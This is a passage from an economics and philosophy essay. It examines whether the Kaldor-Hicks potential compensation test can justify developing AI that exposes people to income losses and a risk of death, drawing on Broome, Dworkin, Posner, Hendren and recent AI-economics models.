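Jones points out that real people would disagree about the gamble. With γ = 2, a year of life is worth 13 times yearly consumption to someone who consumes twice the American average, and 2.5 times to someone who consumes half the average. In the simpler model, with a 1% yearly risk, the richer person would refuse to start, while the poorer one would run AI for about eleven years. Stopping after four and a half years, as the average person prefers, would leave the richer person with an uncompensated loss. This assumes that both get 10% growth. If the owners of AI took all the growth, the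 poorer person would bear the risk and gain nothing, but a model of the average person would give the same answer as before.

The 2025 paper says that the AI labs' choices have huge effects on other people, and it asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax could reduce the danger, but it would not compensate anyone for the danger that remained.

### Broome's objection

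All these calculations put a price on a risk of death before anyone knows who will die. Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argued that this is a mistake. He assumed that the gainers actually pay compensation, because he thought most people accepted that the test is invalid without it.

Broome starts with a project that will certainly kill one known person at once. To keep the case simple, he assumes the victim cannot leave money to anyone. No finite sum would compensate the victim, because money is no use to him once he is dead. His loss is therefore larger than any gain measured in money, and the project fails the test however much good it does for everyone else.

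The economist E. J. Mishan had proposed a way round this. Government projects usually raise the risk of death for many people, each of whom would accept a modest payment, and nobody can name the victims in advance. Suppose a project worth $50 million will kill one of 10,000 people, and each would take $1,000 to run the risk. The compensation comes to $10 million, so the project passes the test. If everyone knew in advance who would die, the project would kill the same person but fail the test, because the other 9,999 people would need nothing and the victim would refuse any sum.

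Broome therefore argues that the price is finite only because no one knows who will die. He imagines a government that plans to close the only treatment centre for a rare and fatal disease. The patients' names are in a sealed box. The closure can pass the test while the box stays shut, but it fails if officials open it. He also imagines that people ignore a risk of one in ten million and ask no compensation for it. A country of 50 million could then kill five of its people at random and record no cost.

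The government does not know who will die, but it knows that someone will, and that no payment would compensate that person. Broome concludes that the project should be valued ex post, when its effects are settled. A valuation made ex ante, before the outcome is known, measures only the expectations the project creates.

He concludes that the compensation test is no use for judging a project that causes a death, not that every such project is wrong. If people used roses for compensation, no number of roses would make up for a serious loss, and many good projects would fail the test only because roses are a poor measure. In the same way, money cannot measure a death. A government would have to weigh the death against the project's benefits in some other way.

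### Replies in defence of valuing risks in advance

James Buchanan and Roger Faith replied in 1979 that one project is a Pareto improvement over another only if everyone affected agrees to it. On their view, if all 10,000 people know the odds and take the $1,000, there is no better evidence that the project suits them. Usher (1985), in *The Value of Life for Decision Making in the Public Sector*, quotes this reply and sides with it against Broome. But the reply applies only to a deal that people have accepted. It does not justify a project when an analyst estimates that people would settle for $1,000 and then pays them nothing, because they have not agreed to the project.

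Linnerooth reports a related argument that Milton Weinstein and colleagues made in 1975 about kidney dialysis. People who are already ill would give almost anything for treatment, so Weinstein and colleagues thought the useful question was whether people would pay for a dialysis centre before they knew who would need it. Someone who doesn't yet know has a reason to care about every possible patient, since she may be any of them. This is a better answer to Broome's charge of unfairness than the appeal to agreement, as long as the risk is spread evenly. It fails for the sealed box, because officials could find out who is ill and choose not to.

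Jones-Lee (1979), in *Trying to value a life*, objected to the assumption that money is worthless to the dying. Many people care about what happens to their families and can leave them money or buy life insurance. Linnerooth, who quotes the passage, agrees with the objection but thinks it changes only the degree of the problem, since most people would still rather live than leave a large estate.

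She takes a position between the two sides. She accepts prices set in advance when the risks are small, because money then keeps nearly the same value for the recipient, but rejects them when the risks are large. This fits the table above, where multiplication works fairly well at 1% but fails by 10%. Her position doesn't address Broome's point that the person who dies has lost everything and kept, at most, a small payment.

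*Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis* examines what happens when people learn that some of them face more risk than others. The information doesn't change their total expected well-being, but it changes the sum of the compensations and can change the test's result. That supports Broome's complaint that the result depends on who knows what. In his 2022 lecture, Broome blames the use of compensation as a measure. He says the badness of a risk is the badness of death multiplied by its probability, so, leaving fairness aside, exposing 10,000 people to a 1-in-10,000 risk is as bad as killing one of them. Valuing risks this way requires comparing one person's good with another's, which Kaldor and Hicks wanted to avoid.

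### A risk that kills everyone or no one

Suppose one AI project will certainly kill 3.4 million Americans, though nobody knows which ones. Another has a 1% chance of killing all 340 million and otherwise harms nobody. Each American has a 1% risk of death in both cases, so the compensation bill is $34 trillion for either project. Jones's 2023 model also treats two such risks alike, though he notes that many people feel they are different.

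Broome's objection applies directly to the project that will certainly kill 3.4 million people. It is weaker against the one that may kill everybody, because it isn't certain that anyone will die. The sealed box now has a 99% chance of being empty and a 1% chance of containing every name. Anyone valuing the project after the event would most likely have no deaths to count. Treating the cost as infinite anyway would mean rejecting any project with the slightest chance of killing someone.

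His point about ignorance still matters if tests could reveal whether the system is lethal. A developer who seeks agreement before running those tests can offer people compensation for a 1% risk. If the tests showed that the system would kill everyone, no amount would be enough. People who take the money without knowing that the developer could have tested first are getting a worse deal than they think.

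The defence of valuing in advance is also somewhat stronger when everyone lives or dies together, because no group survives at another's expense and nobody can complain of having been one of the unlucky ones. By contrast, when a project kills 3.4 million people, the survivors keep benefits that others died for. Even if everyone shares the danger, people can still complain that the owners of AI took most of the gains.

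Two of the replies to Broome are harder to use when the risk is extinction. Jones-Lee's point about families fails because the heirs would die too. Buchanan and Faith require everyone's agreement, which a single person would prevent by refusing to accept a 1% risk of extinction at any price. An average drawn from wages cannot show whether such a person exists.

After extinction, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation, so any payment for that risk has to reach people early enough for them to use it.

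## Checking whether the gainers could really pay

In the textbook version of the test, the government can take the right sum from each gainer and give the right sum to each loser without losing any money on the way. Economists call these lump-sum transfers because the amounts don't depend on anything people do.

A real government doesn't know how much each person has gained or lost, and people who expect to pay have a reason to understate their gains. So it taxes things it can observe, mainly income, and people respond by working less or rearranging their affairs to owe less tax. The transfer cost is the part of each dollar lost between gainer and loser through these responses and administration.

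In the hundred-person example, the exposed people need $540,000 and the gainers have $1,000,000 to pay it from, so the project fails if less than 54 cents of each dollar the gainers pay reaches the exposed people.

### Comparing a project with its alternatives

In *An Efficiency Approach to the Evaluation of Policy Changes*, Coate (2000) compares a proposed policy with the others a government could actually carry out. If one of them would leave everyone at least as well off as the proposal would, and someone better off, the analyst should reject the proposal as inefficient. Otherwise the proposal is a sensible way to bring about the gains and losses it causes, but someone still has to judge whether those are desirable.

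One of his examples is a public project in an economy where half the population earns $20,000 and half earns $100,000. The government loses a fifth of its tax revenue and pays out the rest equally to everyone. The project costs $500 per person and is worth $900 to each rich person and $200 to each poor person. If everyone pays $500, each rich person gains $400 and each poor person loses $300, so the project passes the usual test because total gains exceed total losses. But the government could instead cut the tax rate by about 1.07 percentage points and reduce the equal payments to match. Each poor person would still lose $300, but each rich person would gain about $557, which is more than they would gain from the project.

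The same reasoning applies to the choice between building AI now and building it later with more safeguards. In the earlier figures, waiting costs each gainer $10,000 and saves each exposed person $5,000. If the developer waited and the exposed people reimbursed each gainer's $10,000 loss, each exposed person would pay about $1,100 and still be about $3,900 better off than if the developer built now. Building now is therefore inefficient, although it passes the potential compensation test against a baseline of no AI. One can accept this result without thinking that the exposed ought to pay for their own safety.

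One objection is that the better policy may have no chance of becoming law. Coate accepts that it makes little sense to reject a project in favour of a policy that could never pass, but he adds that political feasibility isn't fixed, since an analyst's advice can change what politicians will accept. A defender of AI can use this objection to dismiss a better policy, but it also applies to compensation. If no legislature would ever vote for the tax that is supposed to repay the exposed, it is hard to say that the gainers could repay them.

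### What it costs to move a dollar

*Measuring economic efficiency using inverse-optimum weights* (Hendren, 2020) estimates the cost of transferring money between income groups. It uses all US income tax returns from 2012 and existing estimates of how people change their earnings when taxes change.

A tax rise that costs people with high incomes $1 brings in only about $0.65, because they earn less when rates rise and so pay less tax. Giving $1 to low earners through the earned income tax credit, a US subsidy for low-paid work, costs the government about $1.15, because some people adjust their earnings to get a larger credit. So low earners receive about $0.57 for each dollar taken from high earners.

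That is barely above the 54 cents the hundred-person project needs. If the exposed people were low earners, each gainer would keep only about $4,500 of the $100,000. In the example they earn $60,000, so paying them costs less. Hendren finds that delivering a dollar to people with incomes above about $43,000 generally costs less than a dollar. At least 65 cents of each dollar would then reach the exposed people, and each gainer would keep about $17,000 or more.

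Hendren multiplies each person's gain or loss by the cost of delivering a dollar to someone at that income, then adds up the results. If the total is positive, some change in the tax schedule could make the project a Pareto improvement. A dollar to the poor counts about 1.77 times as much as a dollar to the rich because it costs more to deliver, so no one has to judge who deserves it more. Weighted this way, US growth between 1979 and 2012 comes to about $15,000 per household instead of $18,000, because so much of it went to people it is expensive to collect from.

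These are prices for small changes to the present tax system. They are a reasonable guide to a project that shifts a little income, but a much weaker one if AI changes what most people earn.

### When the compensation needs compensating

Hendren's weights leave out the effect of a tax reform on wages. If a tax cut leads more nurses to work longer hours, employers can fill their shifts at lower pay, and the nurses lose part of the tax cut. *Generalized compensation principle* (Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2023) looks for an income tax reform that leaves every worker exactly as well off as before a disruption, once these reactions are counted. This is difficult because the reform changes how much people work, and the resulting wage changes create new gains and losses to compensate.

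Let ŵ(y) be the percentage change in the wage of people with income y, T′(y) their marginal tax rate (the tax on their last dollar) and T̂(y) the change in their tax bill. If wages did not react to the reform, the answer would be

T̂(y) / y = (1 − T′(y)) ŵ(y).

The government would change each person's average tax rate by the share of income he lost or gained after tax. Someone who earns $60,000 and loses 1% of his wage loses $600 before tax, or about $460 after tax, so he would get a tax cut of that amount.

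When wages do react, the solution has the form

T̂(y) / y = (1 − T′(y)) ∫ Λ(y, z) [S(z) + K(z)] dz,

where the integral runs from income y to the top. S(z) is the wage shock at income z, suitably scaled. K(z) adds up the further wage changes from each round of compensation. Λ(y, z) is a set of weights that are largest just above y. The tax change at any income therefore depends on what happened to people who earn more.

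Suppose that only people earning $60,000 are hurt. A large tax cut at exactly that income would sharply lower the marginal tax rate of people who earn slightly less. They would work more, which would lower their wages and create new losers. The solution is a smaller cut at $60,000 and further cuts for people who earn less.

Schulz and colleagues call a disruption compensable if the government would have no deficit after making everyone as well off as they were before it. A disruption can raise both total income and tax revenue and still fail this test, because the taxes needed for compensation may destroy more value than the disruption created.

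They applied the method to industrial robots in the United States, using estimates by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how wages change with one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase between 1990 and 2007. Wages fell by 0.76% at the 10th percentile and rose by 0.06% at the 85th. A worker at the 10th percentile, who earned about $9,500 a year, would need a tax cut of $70. A worker at the 85th percentile, who earned about $75,000, would also need a tax cut, of $58, even though robots had raised his wage. Without wage reactions, he would have paid $33 more in tax. The robots fail the test because compensating everyone would leave a budget deficit of $145 per worker, compared with $47 if the government compensated nobody.

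That result shows only that the government could not compensate the losers by taxing wages. Firms in the model earn no profits, so the model leaves out any gains to the robots' owners, which may have been large enough to compensate the losers. This omission matters a lot for AI, because owners may receive much of the gain.

The method has two further weaknesses that matter for AI. First, it is exact only for small shocks. In one set of simulations, it offset at least 95% of losses when the shock cut wages by 1%, but the guaranteed minimum fell to about 54% when the shock cut wages by 10%. Second, it assumes that everyone with the same income is affected in the same way. If AI replaces a translator on $60,000 and helps a nurse on $60,000, an income tax would treat them the same.

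### Whether everyone could gain from AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) sets out conditions under which technical progress can make everybody better off. One is perfect insurance, bought before people know whether they will be workers or innovators. The innovators would then owe the workers a payout when the machines arrived. Without such insurance, everyone can still gain if markets work perfectly and redistribution is costless or cheap enough. If redistribution is too costly, the losers cannot be compensated and have good reason to oppose the technology. If markets work badly, progress can shrink what is available to share, so someone must lose no matter what the government does.

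They are fairly hopeful about the long run. If machines can do any work and people can make as many machines as they like, growth will be limited by something that nobody can produce, such as land. The gains then go to the owners of that resource, and taxing those gains does little harm because the owners can't respond by supplying less. This is the best case for cheap compensation, but it assumes that machines have already replaced labour.

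Jackson and Kanik's *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (July 2026) models the transition to AI. Some workers in the model do tasks that AI can take over, while others are needed to build AI. In one example, the two groups are the same size and earn the same at first, and firms start to adopt AI when its productivity, A, passes 1. If AI companies compete, the replaced workers then earn their starting wage divided by √A, and the builders earn theirs multiplied by √A.

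If everyone earns $50,000 at the start, then when A reaches 4, replaced workers earn $25,000 and builders earn $100,000. A 25% tax on the builders would restore the replaced workers to $50,000 and leave the builders with $75,000. This is the highest rate ever needed. When A reaches 16, a rate below 19% is enough because the builders are so much richer by then.

The model assumes that taxes don't change how much people work, so no money is lost in the transfer. If some were lost, the builders might not be able to compensate the replaced workers when A is just above 1. They gain barely more than those workers lose at that point, so almost all of each dollar would have to reach them. At A = 4, 50 cents of each dollar is enough. If 65 cents arrived, as in Hendren's estimate for middle incomes, the builders could not repay the replaced workers until A was about 2.4.

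Taxing the AI company instead works even less well at first. With a single seller, some of the gain from AI becomes profit, and taxing that profit doesn't change the company's output as long as the company keeps a share. But profit starts very small and grows slowly, while the workers' losses begin at once. In the same example, the whole profit would cover a little over three-quarters of the losses at A = 4, and all of them only from about A = 5.9. Below that level, the government has to tax the builders as well. Jackson and Kanik show that the total gains can be large enough to compensate the workers even when the most obvious source of money, the company's profit, is too small.

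### When payment changes the project

So far, payment has only moved money that AI created, but it can also change what AI does. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, November 2026) models an online marketplace that sells AI-generated work and the work of two creators, one better than the other. The marketplace trains the AI on what the creators make.

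If the platform doesn't pay for training data, it holds down the price of human work so that the weaker creator sells enough to stay, because it would lose her data if she left. If it must share its AI revenue with the creators, she will stay even if she sells nothing, so the platform raises the price of human work and her sales fall to zero. The AI's quality and cost are the same in both cases. With the values in one of the paper's illustrations, AI's share of sales is about 60% without payment and 92.5% with it.

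The table shows who gains and who loses for those values, compared with the market before AI. Each amount is a total divided by the number of consumers, with the model's unit of money set at $1,000.

| Change from before AI | AI, creators unpaid | AI, creators paid |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | −$36 | −$95 |
| Weaker creator | −$5 | +$66 |
| Better creator | +$2 | +$55 |
| Platform | +$323 | +$283 |
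| Total | +$284 | +$309 |

For AI, the analyst has to redo the usual test with the payment included, as Hicks wanted. The usual test uses the unpaid column, where losses are $41 and the platform seems easily able to cover them. Introducing the payment moves the market to the other column, where the creators are well ahead and the consumers have lost more than twice as much. The total still passes the test, but different people need repaying and the bill is larger.

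The weaker creator loses her sales because she gets the money only if she supplies her data. If she instead received a government grant whether or not she stayed, the platform would still have its old reason to protect her sales. Luo and colleagues also find that demand for human work can recover if getting good results from the AI takes enough effort. The model is theoretical and covers one kind of market, so its percentages are not forecasts. But any payment tied to what people do may change their behavior, and a tax on AI companies may change how much AI they build and how dangerous it is.

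### Gains abroad, gains that come late and gains that are not money

All these calculations assume a single government that can tax the gainers and pay the exposed. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) notes that the people who bear AI's costs are generally not the ones who profit, and that companies may move their computing to where taxes are lowest. A country that imports its AI cannot easily tax profits earned abroad. It can tax AI services sold at home, but its own consumers may pay much of that tax.

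The problem is far larger for a risk of catastrophe, because the whole world is exposed. At a 1% risk of death, the bill for Americans alone came to $34 trillion. If the other 7.9 billion people needed only $10,000 each, a tenth of the amount per American, they would add $79 trillion. No existing tax system can collect that sum in the countries where AI companies make their money and pay it out everywhere else. When a defender of AI says that "the gainers" could pay, it is fair to ask which government would collect the money.

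Timing is another difficulty, because people bear the risk while companies are developing AI, but most of the gains come later, if they come at all. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that workers would have had to buy insurance against AI before anyone thought it likely. Once the danger is plausible, the premium is high, and having to pay it is itself a loss.

The gainers could borrow against their future gains and pay the people exposed to the risk now. The earlier estimate, that an extra tenth of US output would cover $34 trillion in eleven years, left out interest. At 5% interest, repayment would take about sixteen years, or about 38 if only 65 cents of each dollar arrived. At rates above roughly 9%, the extra output would not cover the interest. Lenders would probably ask for a high rate, since they would be repaid only if AI succeeded and people survived.

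Finally, some of the largest promised gains are in health and length of life. An analyst can count these as willingness to pay, but collecting the money is harder. Suppose two people each earn $60,000, and AI cures one of them of an illness. She might give up $20,000 a year for the cure, but an income tax can't single her out because their incomes are the same, and taxing both would leave the person who was already healthy worse off. The seller of the cure could charge her directly, but then some patients would go without it and the gain would shrink.

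In Jones's model, longer lives do far more than faster growth to justify a large gamble. But longer life is one of the hardest gains to turn into money for the people exposed to the risk.

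## What the possibility of payment adds when nobody is paid

Suppose the gainers could overcome all these obstacles and repay the people exposed to the risk, but keep the money instead. In the hundred-person example, ninety people are then $6,000 poorer. Someone judging the project has to decide whether it matters that the gainers could have repaid them.

### Redundant or unconvincing

The economist Sen (2000) argues in *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis* that compensation tests are "either redundant or unconvincing". If the gainers compensate the losers, nobody is worse off, and the actual outcome shows that the project is a Pareto improvement without any need to ask what the gainers could have paid. If they don't, some people have lost, and it is unclear in what sense society is better off. Sen imagines someone telling a "dear loser" not to worry, because full compensation is possible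 and the fact that nobody intends to pay it is "merely a difference in distribution".

Kanbur presents the same dilemma, and the economist Ian Little had criticised the test in his *Critique of Welfare Economics* half a century before Sen. Sen still sees a use for asking what people would pay. If a government could give a person either of two things, and she would pay far more for one of them, giving her the other is a waste. But this case involves only one person, so the question of compensation doesn't arise.

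"Redundant" is slightly too strong, because a government that means to compensate people can use the test before a project starts to find out whether the gains will cover the compensation. The other half of the dilemma is the serious problem for the argument about AI. A defender has to explain how the argument's second claim, that the gainers could repay the exposed, supports its third, that development is justified without payment.

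### Derek's book

In *Is Wealth a Value?*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1980) imagines that Derek owns a book he would sell for $2 and that Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book and gives it to Amartya, and Derek gets nothing. Amartya could give Derek $2 and still be $1 better off, so the transfer passes the potential compensation test.

Dworkin asks whether the extra $1 is a gain at all, rather than whether it is worth the injustice to Derek. He expects most people to agree that it is not a gain.

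Dworkin supposes that haggling would cost more than the tyrant's intervention does, to answer the objection that the two men should simply have made a deal. A sale would also reveal nothing new, since everyone already knows what each man would pay or accept. If the tyrant made Amartya pay afterwards, Derek would be better off, but the total would not rise, because Derek would receive exactly what Amartya gave up.

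In a footnote, Dworkin describes a case closer to public policy. A public body needs a piece of land, and there is a price that both it and the owner would accept. Finding that price in court would be expensive, so the court transfers the land for nothing, which saves the expense but leaves the owner with neither the land nor the money. An AI developer could similarly argue that working out what it owes to millions of exposed people would cost too much.

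### From "efficient" to "justified"

Kaldor defended the test as a measure of efficiency and left justice to politics. This is consistent as long as "efficient" means only that the gainers could compensate the losers, but not when people treat the word as a judgment of the project as a whole.

In *Harming Irreparably*, DeMartino (2015) quotes a 1941 passage in which Hicks does so within two sentences. Hicks first says that the test picks out changes that "improve productive efficiency", then that a change is "an unequivocal improvement" if A could compensate B and have something left over. But B has received nothing and could reasonably disagree. Feldman's dictionary entry on the test likewise calls a change that passes "desirable" and better for society, while noting that the compensation is only a theoretical possibility.

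The word "efficient" also has two meanings. Glick and Lozada point out that most economists call a situation efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, but many legal scholars use the word for changes that pass the Kaldor-Hicks test or increase total surplus. A reader who hears that an AI project is efficient may therefore think that it harms nobody. *Social Consensus and the Value of Efficiency* describes scholars who go further, holding that legal rules should promote Kaldor-Hicks efficiency and criticising rules that don't.

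DeMartino argues that economists used the test in this way to defend the market reforms of the 1980s and 1990s, although they expected the reforms to hurt many people. He assumes that harm rather than demonstrating it, so his paper is better evidence of how economists argued than of what the reforms did.

A project's efficiency can help justify it if we add a premise about distribution, such as that the political system will look after the losers. Kanbur imagines a society that guarantees everyone a minimum income, whatever the reason they fall below it. Officials there could judge each project by its total gain alone, because the guarantee would support anyone whom a project made poor. This is the best version of Kaldor's division of labour, but it works only if the guarantee actually exists. It would also leave many losses uncompensated. In the hundred-person example, the exposed people's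 incomes fall from $60,000 to $54,000, so a guaranteed minimum of $30,000 would pay them nothing, and no guaranteed income would help a person whom AI had killed.

Without some premise of this kind, a politician who cites an AI project's efficiency as a reason not to pay compensation is relying on economists to settle whether it should be paid, which Kaldor said they couldn't do.

### A larger total as a good in itself

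Other defenders don't separate efficiency from justice. They say a larger total is good in itself, so a project is justified whenever the gains exceed the losses. The American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner measured the total in dollars and called his principle wealth maximisation. Society's wealth, in this sense, is greatest when each thing belongs to whoever is willing and able to pay the most for it.

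Dworkin illustrates the principle with a sweet-maker whose noisy machine disturbs the doctor next door. Stopping the machine would cost the sweet-maker $10, and running it costs the doctor $9. If the two could bargain freely, the sweet-maker would buy the right to make noise. But if arranging a deal would cost more than $1, a judge who wants to maximise wealth gives the sweet-maker that right for nothing, because the sweet-maker could have paid for it. The sweet-maker ends up with $10 and the doctor with nothing.

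In the hundred-person example, the gains exceed the losses by $460,000. Suppose that no tax or contract could move any money from the gainers to the exposed. The second claim of the AI argument would be false, but the difference would be the same, and a wealth maximiser would still approve the project. Anyone who justifies AI in this way goes straight from the first claim to the third, relying only on the size of the gains and not on the possibility of compensation. Zeytoon-Nejad's case for AI is closer to this than to a compensation argument.

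Such a defender has to say why a larger number of dollars is good. Dworkin adds details to rule out the explanation that Amartya would pay more for the book because he would enjoy it more. Derek is poor, ill and miserable, and the book is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and contented, and would pay $3 because he might read it some day. When the tyrant gives Derek's book to Amartya, total wealth rises and total happiness falls sharply. Dworkin thinks that who would pay more is then as morally irrelevant as whose name comes first in the alphabet.

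Suppose, for example, that Derek has $100 and Amartya has $1 million. On the logarithmic scale used earlier, losing something worth $2 lowers Derek's well-being over 6,000 times as much as gaining something worth $3 raises Amartya's. An article on Econlib points out more generally that we have no grounds to assume a $100 benefit to one person exactly offsets a $100 cost to another.

Posner (1980), in *The Value of Wealth*, defended wealth maximisation as an ethically attractive guide to social policy. Hammond (1982), in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, quotes him as saying that, under this principle, people who can't earn enough to support themselves have no say in how society uses its resources unless someone with wealth cares about them. Posner admitted that this "grates on modern sensibilities". It is especially awkward in a defence of AI, because if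 AI destroyed many people's earning power, it would also make their wishes count for less.

Posner thought that his principle protected people better than utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being. A utilitarian might have to let a sadist hurt people if he enjoyed it enough, whereas Posner would make the sadist pay his victims whatever they demanded. Hammond grants that this works fairly well for adults who can exercise their rights, but asks what would protect young children with callous parents. The protection also depends on the sadist actually paying his victims, so it would not cover people whom a developer exposes to a risk without asking or paying them.

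Advanced AI could make dollars an even worse measure of well-being. Ruan (2026) argues in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that the price of a digital good may fall close to zero while its benefit is immense, and that AI systems may create the wants they satisfy. Near-zero prices affect national output figures more than compensating variations, because an analyst can ask what people would pay for a free service. The problem of created wants is harder to fix. If an AI companion makes its users dependent on it, they will pay more to keep it, and the analyst will record a larger gain.

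A utilitarian can avoid these problems by adding up well-being instead of dollars. On this view, the tyrant's transfer, considered alone, is an improvement if Amartya enjoys the book more than Derek did, and a loss if Derek is the sick man. This view gives a more serious defence of AI. If AI cured common diseases, the extra well-being could exceed the losses even if nobody were compensated.

But this is no longer Kaldor and Hicks's argument, because it compares one person's well-being with another's. A utilitarian who uses the logarithmic scale should also reject the hundred-person project unless the gainers pay the losers. If a project raises total well-being without compensation, it does so whether or not the gainers could have paid.

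Dworkin has a further objection to treating a total as good in itself. It concerns the common comparison of society to a person who puts up with some bad days for a happier life. He doubts that even one person is always better off with more total happiness, however it is spread over her life. More importantly, the person who has the bad days also has the good ones, while in a society different people have them. "We should accept some risk for the sake of AI's benefits" is sensible if the same people bear the risk and get the benefits. If they are different people, saying "we" obscures the question of whether those who bear the risk should be compensated.

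On a more modest view of wealth, the possibility of payment does matter. Dworkin explains that someone might value extra wealth because a society can use it for other things, such as reducing poverty. A society could also use AI's gains to compensate the people exposed to its risks. But on this view the money is valuable for what people do with it, so a defender can't count the good that compensation would do while the gainers keep the money.

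### What being able to pay does show

The table compares four options in the hundred-person example, assuming that moving the money costs nothing.

| Option | Each of 10 gainers | Each of 90 exposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Project, no payment | +$100,000 | −$6,000 | +$460,000 |
| Project, $6,000 to each exposed person | +$46,000 | $0 | +$460,000 |
| Project, $7,000 to each exposed person | +$37,000 | +$1,000 | +$460,000 |

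If payment is feasible, the exposed do better with the paid project than with the unpaid one, and the gainers do better with the paid project than with no project. The gainers would rather keep everything, but the total gain is the same in all three versions, so its size is no reason to prefer the unpaid project. Someone who wants each gainer to keep the $54,000 they would otherwise pay has to give a different reason.

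DeMartino quotes Kaldor's remark that in the argument for free trade "the fate of the landlords is wholly irrelevant". Kaldor's reason was that fully repaying the landlords would not destroy the benefits of free trade. This is a good reason not to let the landlords' losses block free trade, but it is an equally good reason to repay them, because the country could have both free trade and compensation.

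The ability to pay also removes an excuse. A defender of AI who says that the gainers could repay everyone can't consistently add that compensation is unaffordable. The excuse becomes less plausible as the promised gains grow. If AI brought each gainer $1 million instead of $100,000, repaying the exposed would still take $54,000 from each gainer, but that would be 5.4% of the gain instead of 54%. Transfer costs would raise the amount, but anyone who predicts enormous wealth from AI should also expect compensation for lost income to be easy to afford.

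The gainers from AI could compensate the exposed, but that alone doesn't prove they owe anything. A billionaire could pay a stranger's rent without having a duty to. The gainers have a reason to pay that the billionaire doesn't, because the project that makes them richer also harms the exposed, and they would still be ahead after paying. A defender of going ahead without payment might answer that the exposed will get their share in other ways, or would have agreed to the project. An opponent might say that the exposed have a right not to bear the risk at all, in which case the project could be wrong even if they were paid.

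In the AI argument, the first two claims favour development with payment over no development, and they give a reason to choose payment over non-payment. This differs from the conclusion usually drawn from them. If the risk of death is so high that no sum would be enough, as it is in Jones's model when it exceeds about 14%, the second claim fails and can't support either the project or payment.

### When payment is not politically available

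A defender can reply that the comparison includes an option nobody has. Perhaps the legislature would allow the AI project but would never pass the tax needed to compensate people. The choice is then between the project without compensation and no project. Someone who insists on payment may block AI altogether, and those who would have gained from it could include sick people whom AI would have cured.

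If compensation can't be paid, the possibility of paying it has no bearing on the choice. A defender who tells people asking for the money that payment is impossible can't also cite its possibility in support of the project. He has to appeal to the size of the gains, or to some other moral principle, to justify making ninety people $6,000 poorer so that ten can each become $100,000 richer.

It also matters who has made payment unavailable. A regulator that can license or refuse an AI system but cannot raise a tax has to take the absence of payment as given. A company that lobbies against every compensation bill cannot fairly plead that compensation is politically impossible, because it is helping to make it so.

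Politics can also rule out a project that doesn't compensate the people it harms. Kanbur points out that people who lose from a reform resist it, and the fight uses up some of the gains. If losers fight harder over each dollar than gainers do, a reform that compensates them may be the only one that can pass, even if its total gain is smaller. He therefore wants governments to design a reform and its compensation together, for example by combining freer trade with short-term payments and long-term training for people who lose their jobs.

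Advocates of a reform that leaves the losers uncompensated may try to act before resistance can form. DeMartino says this was one purpose of the rapid market reforms known as shock therapy. He quotes the economist Jeffrey Sachs telling Polish legislators in 1989 to work out how much society could take and "then move three times quicker than that". If an AI developer moves quickly for the same reason, the lack of organised opposition doesn't show that the people exposed to the risk have accepted their losses.

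The exposed have the most bargaining power before the project starts, when the gainers still need permission. Once the gainers have the money, they have much less reason to pay. A legislature that wants the exposed to be compensated should therefore approve the project and the payment in the same law. If the gainers refuse to pay and the project doesn't go ahead, the exposed are as well off as they would have been with exact compensation, since the table shows $0 for them in both cases. The gainers bear the cost of refusing, which they could have avoided by paying. But if a rival would build the same system anyway, the exposed would still lose $6,000 each after a refusal, along with the chance of being paid by this developer.

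## Whether the exposed are repaid in other ways or would have agreed

Someone who wants AI development to go ahead without compensation can argue that the exposed won't lose overall, because other projects or the tax system may make up their losses, or because AI may do them more good than harm. The exposed may also have accepted the risk in advance. Any of these would give a reason for not paying them that the size of the gains alone can't provide.

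### Losses that balance out over many projects

In 1938 the economist Harold Hotelling argued that railways and bridges should charge each user only what an extra user costs, with taxes covering the rest. Some taxpayers would then pay for bridges they never cross. Hotelling answered that if a government builds many such projects across the country, the benefits will fall roughly at random and most people everywhere will come out ahead. Hicks took up the idea in 1941. He thought that if a society made every change that passes the test, almost everyone would very probably be better off after enough time. In 1972 the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky restated the argument in terms of probability.

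Suppose each project gives a person +2 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, and the results are independent. Each project is worth 0.8 to her on average, so 100 projects have an expected total of +80, with a standard deviation of about 15. Her chance of a net loss is 40% after one project, about 5% after ten, and less than one in ten million after 100. Working out who lost what on each project would cost a lot and change little. This is a good argument for not doing so with roads, zoning and ordinary regulation.

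Repeated projects leave nearly everyone better off only if the losses fall on different people each time. If the same 40 people in every 100 lose from every project, the average is still +80, but 60 people end up with +200 and 40 with −100. Even a correlation of 0.2 between a person's results on any two projects raises the standard deviation of people's totals to about 67 and leaves more than one person in ten with a net loss. Successive AI systems are likely to concentrate losses in this way, because each may take work from the same translators, clerks and programmers.

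The losses also have to be small enough for later gains to cover. A translator who loses 100 when AI replaces her profession is still 20 behind after 100 ordinary projects, and if she is sixty, she may not have time for that many.

If we add an AI project with a 10% chance of killing her to the start of the series, her expected total from the other projects falls from 80 to 72, not counting the loss of her life. If she dies, no later project can compensate her. If the AI project comes at the end, she already has her 80, but that doesn't compensate her for this risk because she would have had it without the AI project.

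Repetition increases the risk of a fatal loss. If each of the 100 projects has a 1% chance of ending the series, she has only a 37% chance of reaching the end. Taking many gambles with good odds protects people against ordinary losses, but not against fatal ones, and extinction would end the series for everyone at once.

*In Defense of the Kaldor-Hicks Criterion* (Mukoyama, 2023) relies on financial markets instead of repetition. In its model, two groups each have 5 units to consume in each of two periods. A policy that might go ahead in the second period would give one group 11 more units and take 1 from the other. Beforehand, the likely losers can buy claims from the likely winners that pay out only if the policy goes ahead. These claims are cheap if the policy is unlikely. At a 1% chance, the likely losers pay about 0.03 units for claims that would pay out 6. If the policy then goes ahead,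 each group has about 10 units, instead of 16 for the winners and 4 for the losers.

Here the winners actually compensate the losers, without government help. But a policy can pass the test and still leave the losers worse off on average once they have paid for the hedge. If the winners gained 2 units instead of 11, the losers would pay about 0.014 units for claims that would leave them half a unit ahead if the policy happened. If the policy has a 1% chance of happening, that half unit is worth only 0.005 units on average.

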